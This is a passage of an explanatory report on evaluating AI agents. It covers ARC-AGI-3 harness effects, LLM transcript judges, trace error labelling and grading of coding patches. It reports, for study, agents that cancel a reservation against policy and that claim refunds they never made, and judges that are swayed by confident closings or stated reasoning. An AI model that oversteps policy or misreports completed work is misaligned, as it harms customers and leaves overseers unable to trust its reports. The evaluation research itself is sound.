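The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout. But such analogies aren't always harmful. Liu, Warrier and colleagues found them in 26 of 119 successful LLM runs, including one in which the agent compared the game to peg solitaire.

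The two models tended to fail differently, though this can't be seen from their scores, which were both below 0.5%. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. In ar25, for example, it identified the game's central mirror effect, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Correcting a rule might have helped Opus, while GPT-5.5 needed to choose among the rules it had already considered.

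The analysis doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's official runs didn't return its reasoning, so the team ran it separately in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to explain more. It may have behaved differently there than in the scored runs.

### How much of the failure came from the test

GPT-5.5's habit of starting again with a new theory could also have been a memory problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticised the official harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

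OpenAI changed two settings. One retained the reasoning between actions, and the other, *compaction*, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, since the scoring penalises extra actions so heavily.)

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly, The Decoder reported. It has since begun publishing two scores, one from the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and one from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's (2026) report on the foundation's December announcement, in *ARC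 Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The results page doesn't name the harness behind Claude's 97.7%, but it is presumably the adapter, because Claude's Standard score is much lower.)

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra recovered nearly all the points it had lost with the Standard harness. The difference was even larger at low reasoning effort, where the model scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. A model that can infer the rules but doesn't write them down well enough will do badly with the Standard harness, which is a weakness, but a different one from being unable to infer them.

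The two settings explain less of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, recovering 25 of the 87 points it had lost on the public games. Differences between models mattered too. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test in July, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's higher score to stronger reasoning. That comparison is uncertain, because critics questioned whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

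How the harness presents the game can also cause false beliefs. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20 in different formats. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when given the grid as raw numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given an image. On a harder level, it ran out of actions with only screenshots, but won in 6 when Banwait also explained the objects and rules.

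This is a replacement experiment like the one with human plans for web tasks, except that it supplies a correct explanation of the game instead of a correct plan. The model could evidently plan once it knew the rules. Banwait concludes that perception was the main problem, but the explanation covered the game's mechanics as well as what was on the screen, so the test can't distinguish misreading the grid from misunderstanding the rules. Each result also comes from a single run.

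Execution seems to have been the smaller problem. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

### Working models written as programs

An evaluator reading a trace has to piece together the agent's working model from scattered remarks, but can run that model if the agent writes it as a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes Python code to represent the game, predict the effect of each action, recognise a win and search for a plan, and three tools test that code.

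1. A model verifier replays the agent's past actions in the program and compares the predicted screens with the recorded ones.
2. A planner verifier checks that the planner can find a winning route inside the program for levels the agent has already solved.
3. A plan executor runs a new plan in the program and the real game together, and stops at the first screen that differs.

These tools can help an evaluator find the cause of a failure. If the executor stops at a mismatch, the working model is wrong. If the program is right but the planner misses a winning route in it, the fault is in the planning. If every screen matches until the program predicts a win that doesn't happen, the agent has misunderstood the goal, which is also a modelling error.

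Replay might have shown that the teleport theory in ka59 was false. A teleport should leave the character's old position empty, so a recorded screen that still showed a character there would have contradicted the theory.

A match proves less than a mismatch, because replay covers only situations the agent has already met. Suppose one program moves the character to any cell the agent clicks, and another does so only if no wall is in the way. Both match until the agent clicks a cell on the other side of a wall.

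Rodionov's agent, using GPT-5.5, completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12%. It scored 96.34% on cn04. It completed every level of ls20 and scored 57.02%, whereas GPT-5.5 had scored 0% on that game in the replay that ARC Prize described. Rodionov did most of the development on ls20, but the agent contained no code specific to any game. The same model could therefore learn rules that it had missed in the official test.

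Writing a program didn't prevent every false theory. On dc22, the agent took 1,586 actions without completing a level, although the older GPT-5.4 completed four. Rodionov suggests that an agent may commit too early to a wrong program and keep refining it, much as Opus did with its theory in ka59.

In a follow-up experiment, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested which parts of the design helped by comparing four versions of a simpler agent. One described the game in text, the second also had to maintain a program, the third was also prompted to simplify that program, and the fourth also had verification tools. All four could run code. Across two models and two levels of reasoning effort, the version with verification always scored highest, though sometimes narrowly and with much more computation. The program alone was less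 useful, and with GPT-5.5 the text version outscored it at both effort levels.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model evidently doesn't need to maintain a program to play well, although verification still raised its score and let it finish every level at lower effort. The program is still useful to evaluators because it lets them test the model's beliefs.

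Another system, Schema, also has the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against past observations. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports Schema's score with GPT-5.6 Sol, so four setups can be compared on the same model and games.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | 13.3% |
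| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's agent with verification | About 99% |

Most of the points that GPT-5.6 Sol lost in the official test could therefore be recovered without changing the model. But the last two setups also let it run code, which can search for routes and store information, so those scores measure the model and its tools together. The Schema team also reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised its score. The public games came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have seen them in training, though that applies to every row.

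### When a modelling error is fatal

Agents can win while still holding some false beliefs about a game's rules. In the successful LLM runs that Liu, Warrier and colleagues studied, the agents later corrected 451 of their 593 false beliefs about the rules, but the other 142 have no recorded correction.

If an agent chooses whichever action looks best in its working model, an error in the model can be fatal only if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose the bakery's agent must choose between one round of 140 miles and two shorter rounds that total 155 miles. If it wrongly thinks a van can travel 160 miles, it chooses the single round and the van runs out of charge. On a day when one 60-mile round reaches every shop, the agent would make the same choice if it knew the correct range, so the error does no harm. Even an error that changes the choice isn't always fatal, since it may only add a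 few miles.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, developed a related measure, *decision-relevant prediction error* (DRPE). It counts errors only in the variables that affect the decision:

$$\mathrm{DRPE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

Here $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of variable *j* after *t* steps, $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the value the model predicts, and *H* is the number of steps. The weights $w_j$ sum to 1 and are zero for irrelevant variables. The result is an average over many starting points and actions. Giving every variable the same weight produces the ordinary total error.

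Suppose a game has two variables, the position of a key and the colour of a lamp, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the key matters. One model gets the key wrong by 0.2 and the lamp right, while another gets the lamp wrong by 0.2 and the key right. Over a single step, both have a total error of 0.02, but the first has a DRPE of 0.04 and the second has a DRPE of 0.

The experiments used a small grid in which an agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six variables were relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six were irrelevant, such as the position of a distracting object. Wang, Fan and Huang added errors to different variables and used the same planner with every model. Two models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had errors only in irrelevant variables, but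 37% of the time with the one that had errors mainly in relevant variables.

Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with DRPE. Small errors in relevant variables also did no harm, because the planner rounded each position to the nearest cell and an error of less than half a cell left its choice unchanged.

Whether a variable matters depends on the task. In the first task, a colour had no effect, and a model that often got it wrong still succeeded 97% of the time. In a second task, the colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a trap, and the same model's success rate fell to 82%. Similarly, the workshop's missing cushion limit made no difference with seven cushions but led to an impossible plan with four, and the teleport theory in ka59 was good enough for level 1 but not for level 2.

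DRPE is less reliable for models that learn from data. Among seven such models, the one with the lowest DRPE succeeded only 4% of the time. An average can hide a rare but decisive mistake. One model had small average errors, but its training data rarely included the agent picking up the key, so it failed to predict that the agent would then be carrying it. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable and never succeeded. Wang, Fan and Huang knew in advance which variables mattered, and when they tried to estimate this from data, they failed.

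Exact replay, as Rodionov uses it, has the same weakness as total error. A program fails the test whether it draws a decorative border in the wrong colour or has a false rule about walls. To test whether an error makes the plan fail, an evaluator could run the same planner on the agent's program and on a correct one, then try both plans in the game. This can be done for the public ARC-AGI-3 games because their source code is available. For a bakery's delivery rounds, someone would first have to build the correct model.

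## Transcript judges: what an LLM grader catches and misses

An evaluator can use the source code of a public ARC-AGI-3 game to check an agent's beliefs about the rules. A company whose agent serves customers usually has neither a reference like this nor an answer key, so it may use an LLM judge to read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well this works on τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, where agents can change a company's database. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with and without safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four graders scored every run:

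- *Native scoring*, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- The *LLM judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of tool calls, then answers pass or fail.
- The *judge with the policy* works the same way but also receives the company's rules.
- The *boundary check* is a simple rule that uses no language model. It passes a run if the database changed when the task called for a change, or stayed the same when it didn't.

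In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the run. Native scoring failed it because the final database was wrong, and the boundary check failed it because the task called for no changes. If the agent believed the policy allowed the cancellation, it had made a modelling error. Correcting that belief would have changed the plan from cancelling to refusing, so the strategy was also at fault.

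### Consistent but lenient

When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

A grader that passed every run would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts improved agreement by less than three percentage points. The judge's consistency is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the judge gave failing verdicts to only about 5% of runs. A grader that failed runs at random at that rate would give the same run the same verdict twice about 90% of the time.

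Native scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without looking at any grader's verdict or the answer key. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. On task correctness, native scoring agreed with their labels on an estimated 82% of runs, the boundary check on 77% and the judge on 58%, compared with 57% for a grader that passed every run.

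On policy compliance, no grader did better than labeling every run "compliant". The two people also found compliance hard to judge, agreeing on 65% of runs at first and 74% after clarifying the criteria.

Eleven of the 120 runs contained a forbidden change to the database. In the main experiment, which shortened long transcripts, the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im then gave three judges the full transcripts.

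| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made little difference to the two weaker judges. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol became stricter rather than more accurate, catching every forbidden change but also marking most of the correct runs as failures.

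Eleven runs are too few for precise comparisons. Sol's 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%, and the range would be wider if several runs came from the same task.

The boundary check's perfect score also follows from the definition of a forbidden change. A run counted only if the two people rejected the agent's decision and the database had changed when the task called for no change. The check looks for that same database condition. It caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the two people found a wrong decision about the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent got its content or timing wrong. For example, the check would pass an agent that refunded the wrong amount.

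An LLM grader can also be too strict when evidence is missing from its input. In one of Im's safeguards, GPT-4.1 mini had to approve each database change before it was made. In a retail run it rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The safeguard cut off each message after 800 characters, and the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's output. But missing text doesn't explain the judge's leniency, because its verdicts barely changed when it was given full transcripts.

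### Confident endings and narrow questions

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, points to a more likely cause. Advani searched 9,876 published τ²-bench runs for false successes, such as an agent telling a customer that it has issued a refund when the database shows none. Five LLM judges then graded a sample of 295 runs under several prompts.

The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges rated runs as more complete when the agent sounded confident, whether or not it had done the work. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, although it had trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark.

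This was a hard test for the judges, because Advani identified false successes partly by their confident closing messages. But those are also the failures a customer is least likely to notice. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can also sway judges, even when its actions stay the same.

Newer judges that answer narrower questions do better. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether an agent's work met individual criteria and matched the consensus of human annotators on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%). It leaned towards leniency, passing 16% of the cases that people failed and failing 8% of those they passed. These figures aren't directly comparable with Im's because they cover single criteria rather than whole runs and come from a newer model.

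### Labelling errors and scoring stages

Evaluators can label each error in a trace to find out whether the plan or its execution failed. For TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with software experience record each error's location, category, impact and supporting evidence. The traces come from agents that answered research questions (the GAIA benchmark) or fixed software (SWE-bench).

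In TRAIL, reasoning errors include invented facts and misread tool outputs. Planning errors include forgetting earlier instructions, repeating the same tool call and drifting from the goal. System execution errors include timeouts and missing access keys. TRAIL also counts badly formatted outputs and ignored instructions as reasoning errors, and these make up 353 of the 841 errors, so an agent with many "reasoning errors" may have reasoned well but formatted its answers badly.

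*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores stages of the run instead, with a separate LLM judge for each measure. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. *Plan quality* is how well the plan suits the goal. *Plan adherence* is how closely the agent's actions follow the plan, whether or not the plan is good. Other judges cover logical consistency, efficiency, the choice and use of tools, and whether the agent met the goal.

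A bakery agent that plans to visit shops in alphabetical order and does so should score low for plan quality and high for plan adherence. The agent that misread the vans' range should score high on both, because it chose a good method and followed it. Its error belongs under tool use or logical consistency, which cover misread information. GPA has no separate score for the working model.

### Finding the error and its location

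Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on TRAIL in 2025. Its joint accuracy, which requires getting both an error's location and category right, was 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, compared having GPT-5.4 read the whole trace at once with having it judge each step separately and adding further checks on the run as a whole.

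| GPT-5.4 on TRAIL | Whole trace at once | Separate steps and overall checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research traces: right location | 29.2% | 82.3% |
| Research traces: right location and category | 14.6% | 61.6% |
| Software traces: right location | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Software traces: right location and category | 1.4% | 63.8% |

The model is the same in both columns, so much of the difficulty came from searching a very long document. About 23% of the software traces didn't fit into its input when given whole.

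However, these percentages are shares of the errors the judge reported, so a judge that reported only the most obvious errors could score well while missing many others. The human labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid input. The annotators at first placed the error in the tool's step and later in the language model's step, though the cause was the same each time.

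On half of the research traces, Jia and colleagues' specialised judges, which used Claude Sonnet 4, found 267 of 281 labelled errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single judge with TRAIL's prompt and a description of the agent found 154 and located 138. Splitting the work may not explain the whole gap, because the specialised judges also had worked examples and prompts that the team had refined on the other half of the traces. The plan-quality judge did worst, finding 10 of 15 errors, but 15 errors are too few to assess it reliably.

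Most long runs contain errors, so finding one doesn't necessarily explain why a run failed. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 67.7% of 2,790 research runs. A developer usually wants to know which error caused the failure, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested whether an LLM could identify it in failed runs. With a direct prompt, the LLM picked the exact critical step only 25.7% of the time. A method that gathers evidence for each suspected error raised this to 34.1%.

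Results like these also depend on what information the judge gets from the trace. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set of runs with planted errors in which the agent's written reasoning stops at the error, so a judge could locate the error without understanding it. Too little information makes errors harder to locate. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o saw only the name, status and attributes of each step in TRAIL's traces, and never identified the exact step with the error. Always guessing the middle step was right for 10% of the research traces and 3% of the software traces.

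### Judges that make the same mistake

A judge can also find the faulty line and approve of it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs that merge overlapping or touching intervals. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. After each round of eight programs, the two highest-scoring were the starting point for the next. A second set of tests, not used for selection, measured whether the programs were correct.

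In two series of 96 programs each, 90 programs in one and 93 in the other scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, although they don't touch. Opus identified the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

Gozel then asked Opus to solve the task itself. It succeeded once in three attempts, and its solutions contained variants of the program's modelling error, which was to treat 2 and 3 as touching despite the gap between them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the task in all three attempts. When Haiku was the judge, only 4 of 96 programs got a high score but failed the hidden tests.

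One defence is to make the judge solve the task first and then compare each program with its own solution. On the interval task, this reduced the number of wrongly approved programs to zero in both series. On another task, reading durations written as text, Opus's solution was wrong, and the number of wrongly approved programs rose from 37 to 50 in one series and from 41 to 75 in the other. A corrupted reference solution misled the judges of physics answers in a similar way.

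The experiment used only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect, and three attempts give only a rough measure of a judge's ability. But the pattern matches what Ma and colleagues found with olympiad proofs, where o3 inflated scores the most on problems it couldn't solve.

### Whether separate scores are independent

Three scores for one run may contain much less than three pieces of evidence. Of the 120 runs that Im and a colleague labelled, 68 passed on the task, 83 on the policy and 67 on the decision to change the database. If these labels were unrelated, the number of runs that passed on all three would be about

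$$120\times\frac{68}{120}\times\frac{83}{120}\times\frac{67}{120}\approx 26.$$

The actual number was 55. Some overlap is legitimate, because a forbidden cancellation fails the task, breaks the policy and is a wrong decision about the database. But deducting points for all three would count the same mistake three times.

TRAIL's categories also overlap. In one trace, an agent answered from memory instead of using its search tool as planned. The annotators labelled this step both as "goal deviation", a planning error, and as "instruction non-compliance", a reasoning error. Madvil and colleagues point out that both labels describe the same behaviour.

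The GPA measures share errors to a similar extent. People assigned each of the 281 errors to about two of the six measures on average, for 570 assignments in total. The LLM judges also flagged errors that people had assigned only to other measures. The published precision and recall imply that the plan-quality judge flagged 27 errors, only 10 of which people had assigned to plan quality, and that the plan-adherence judge flagged 111, of which people had assigned 57 to plan adherence. A low plan-quality score may therefore reflect a fault in how the agent carried out the plan.

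Using one language model for every judge also makes the judges more likely to miss the same errors. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors escape both, but if the judges share misconceptions, up to 30% do. Combining an LLM judge with a different kind of grader should reduce this overlap. In *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, a run's process passes only if both programmed rules and an LLM judge approve it. This prevents a lenient judge from excusing a broken rule, but a false alarm from either grader fails the run.

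To test whether a judge scores plans independently of execution, evaluators could pair the same plan with one good and one bad execution, then ask the judge to score only the plan. If the plan scored lower with the bad execution, the judge would be grading the outcome.

### One rubric or several criteria

In a report from the research organisation RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that separate criteria often make judges less accurate. Where separate criteria do improve accuracy, they are worth having even when they overlap.

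Dev and colleagues compared LLM scores with expert scores on four kinds of work: school essays, replies to harmful requests, answers about biology techniques, and agents' attempts at a computational biology task. With a *single rubric*, the judge reads all the instructions at once and gives one score. They also used two methods that break the grading into parts. For the essays and the replies to harmful requests, *criteria decomposition* had another LLM divide the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, with weights fitted to artificial examples. For the two biology sets, the *list-of-items* method asked about one required element at a time and added up the yes-or-no answers.

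The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scoring scale, first with a single rubric and then with split grading.

| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
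| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions are the smaller models on the biology answers, where the lists have up to 22 items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to keep many criteria in mind at once. The differences are large for harmful requests, but many of the others are within the margin of error. (The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with older or weaker judges, not with split grading.)

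These results seem to conflict with the gains from specialised judges on TRAIL and from problem-specific criteria in modelling contests. One reason may be that the judges had different targets. For the essays and the harmful requests, the judge had to reproduce a person's overall score, and a weighted sum of criteria can differ from that score even if every criterion is marked correctly. The experts who scored the replies to harmful requests were essentially judging only whether the model had complied, so nine subcriteria could give partial marks to a reply that deserved none. Jia and colleagues instead counted the errors a judge found, which rewards looking in more places.

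The source of the criteria matters too. An LLM wrote the decomposed criteria in RAND's test, while experts checked the criteria for the modelling contests. The contest study also compared specific criteria with generic ones, whereas RAND's single rubrics were already specific to the work. For the biology answers, the single rubric was the experts' own scoring guide. Both sets of results are consistent with using a detailed rubric that the judge reads all at once.

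Madvil and colleagues mainly divided the transcript rather than the rubric. TRAIL's software traces average more than 600,000 tokens (short pieces of text a model processes), while the longest transcripts in RAND's test had tens of thousands. Dividing a transcript helps when it is too long for the judge to track, but dividing a short one can hide necessary context.

RAND's judges are also old models, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Splitting the work lowered accuracy in RAND's comparison but reduced false alarms for *OptArgus*, the auditor of optimisation models. Repeating RAND's comparison with current models would show whether splitting the work still lowers accuracy.

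## Software tasks: passing tests, lucky passes and must-pass criteria

Software is one of the easier fields to grade by outcome because a test suite runs the agent's code, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work. An LLM judge, by contrast, can accept the claims in a confident transcript without checking them. But tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and the project's maintainers also have to read, trust and later change the code.

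An agent that works on an existing project submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, usually in a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, someone responsible for the project, reviews the request and either merges the patch or asks for changes.

### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was an early comparison of tests with manual review. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the human-written tests, and passed those tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

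| Fault | 11 requests that failed the tests | 4 requests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four requests passed every test, so the 25% in the last column is a single request, whose core function was wrong. The other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each passing request mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

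Most of these faults are in the implementation, because the agent had often found a working approach. One published example is a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version has a branch for a count of zero, but the line above adds one to the count, so that branch can never run. No test of the function's output could detect the unreachable branch, though a careful reader would want it removed.

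METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed. The newest model dates from 2025, and none of the models could revise its patches after a review, which human contributors normally do.

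### Scoring whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October, grades current models by this stricter standard. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, and each task took over 40 hours. The grading mostly follows the first version of the benchmark, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

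The criteria cover much more than ordinary tests do. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another limits which files the agent may change and how much it may change them. An LLM reviews qualities such as readability.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on *thoroughness*, meaning requirements that the agent should infer from the request and the code. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of the program, and a related part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported part would pass a test written for that part, but it has made a modelling error by assuming that the bug was confined there.

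Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Weaker models fell much further. Kimi K3, for example, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst of eight models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 percentage points. These changes can't be attributed to the stricter criteria alone, because the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines.

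A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so these scores are not merge rates. The share of Opus 5.5's patches that cleared every blocker must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher.

### Correct patches from a poor process

FrontierCode examines the finished patch more closely than a test suite does. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines how the agent produced the patch, and defines a *lucky pass* as a run whose patch passes the tests despite a poor process, such as repeated blind attempts or no checking.

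Their tool, AgentLens, scores the process in three steps and uses no LLM.

1. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploration at the start of a run and as verification if the agent has already edited that file.
2. It merges other passing runs of the same task into a map of known solutions. Steps that the runs share form a single path, and the map branches where they differ.
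3. It compares the run with the map and calculates a score out of 100.

The score that sorts runs into tiers is

$$q=0.25C+0.25H+0.18S+0.12W+0.10A+0.10O,$$

where every part runs from 0 to 100. *C* is how much of the closest known solution the run covered. *H* measures coherence, which falls when the agent backtracks or retries blindly. *S* is the share of the solution's stages that the run reached, *W* compares the order of the stages, and *A* compares the order of the individual steps. *O* is 100 if the patch passed and 0 if it failed.

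Suppose an agent passes the tests after a disorganised run without verification, with *C* = 20, *H* = 30, *S* = 67, *W* = 40 and *A* = 20. Its score is about 41. Passing runs that score 70 or more are "Ideal", those from 47 to just under 70 are "Solid", and those below 47, like this one, are "Lucky".

Sahoo and colleagues applied this to runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal, 785 Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. The Lucky percentage depends on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, which the team took from a pilot study. In that study, the cut-off was the value that best separated passing runs from failing ones, but on a different combined score.

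| Type of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated poorly organised attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests were too weak to reject |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick change and never checked it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Used an approach unlike the known solutions |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at great length without focus |

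Ranking the models by the average process score of their passing runs, instead of by pass rate, changes the position of all eight.

| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky share of passes | Process score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 66.2 | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 67.4 | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 18.7% | 56.7 | 77.3% |
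| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 19.4% | 56.1 | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 23.2% | 54.7 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 15.3% | 58.3 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 7.6% | 59.2 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 4.1% | 63.4 | 34.9% |

The process ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, so GPT-4o's rise from eighth to third doesn't seem to come from solving only the easier tasks. Its higher rank doesn't make it a better engineer than Claude Opus 4.6, which solves more than twice as many tasks. The process ranking may also be biased towards the models that pass most often, since they supply most of the runs in the maps and other models lose marks for working differently.

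### Whether the route matters

The defence of outcome scoring is that a patch can be correct however the agent found it. Users only run the patch, and people also solve problems by trial and error. AgentLens's categories give this some support for 62 of its 122 lucky passes. Of these, 15 were divergent-but-valid runs that scored low largely because they departed from the known solutions, much as web agents lose marks for departing from a human plan. The other 47 wasted time through brute force or excessive exploration, but nothing in their description implies a faulty patch.

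Forty-one of the lucky passes are partial fixes that passed because the visible tests were insufficient, although Sahoo and colleagues describe lucky passes as correct patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) criticises that benchmark's tests as both too narrow and too wide. The company's audit found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, as Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

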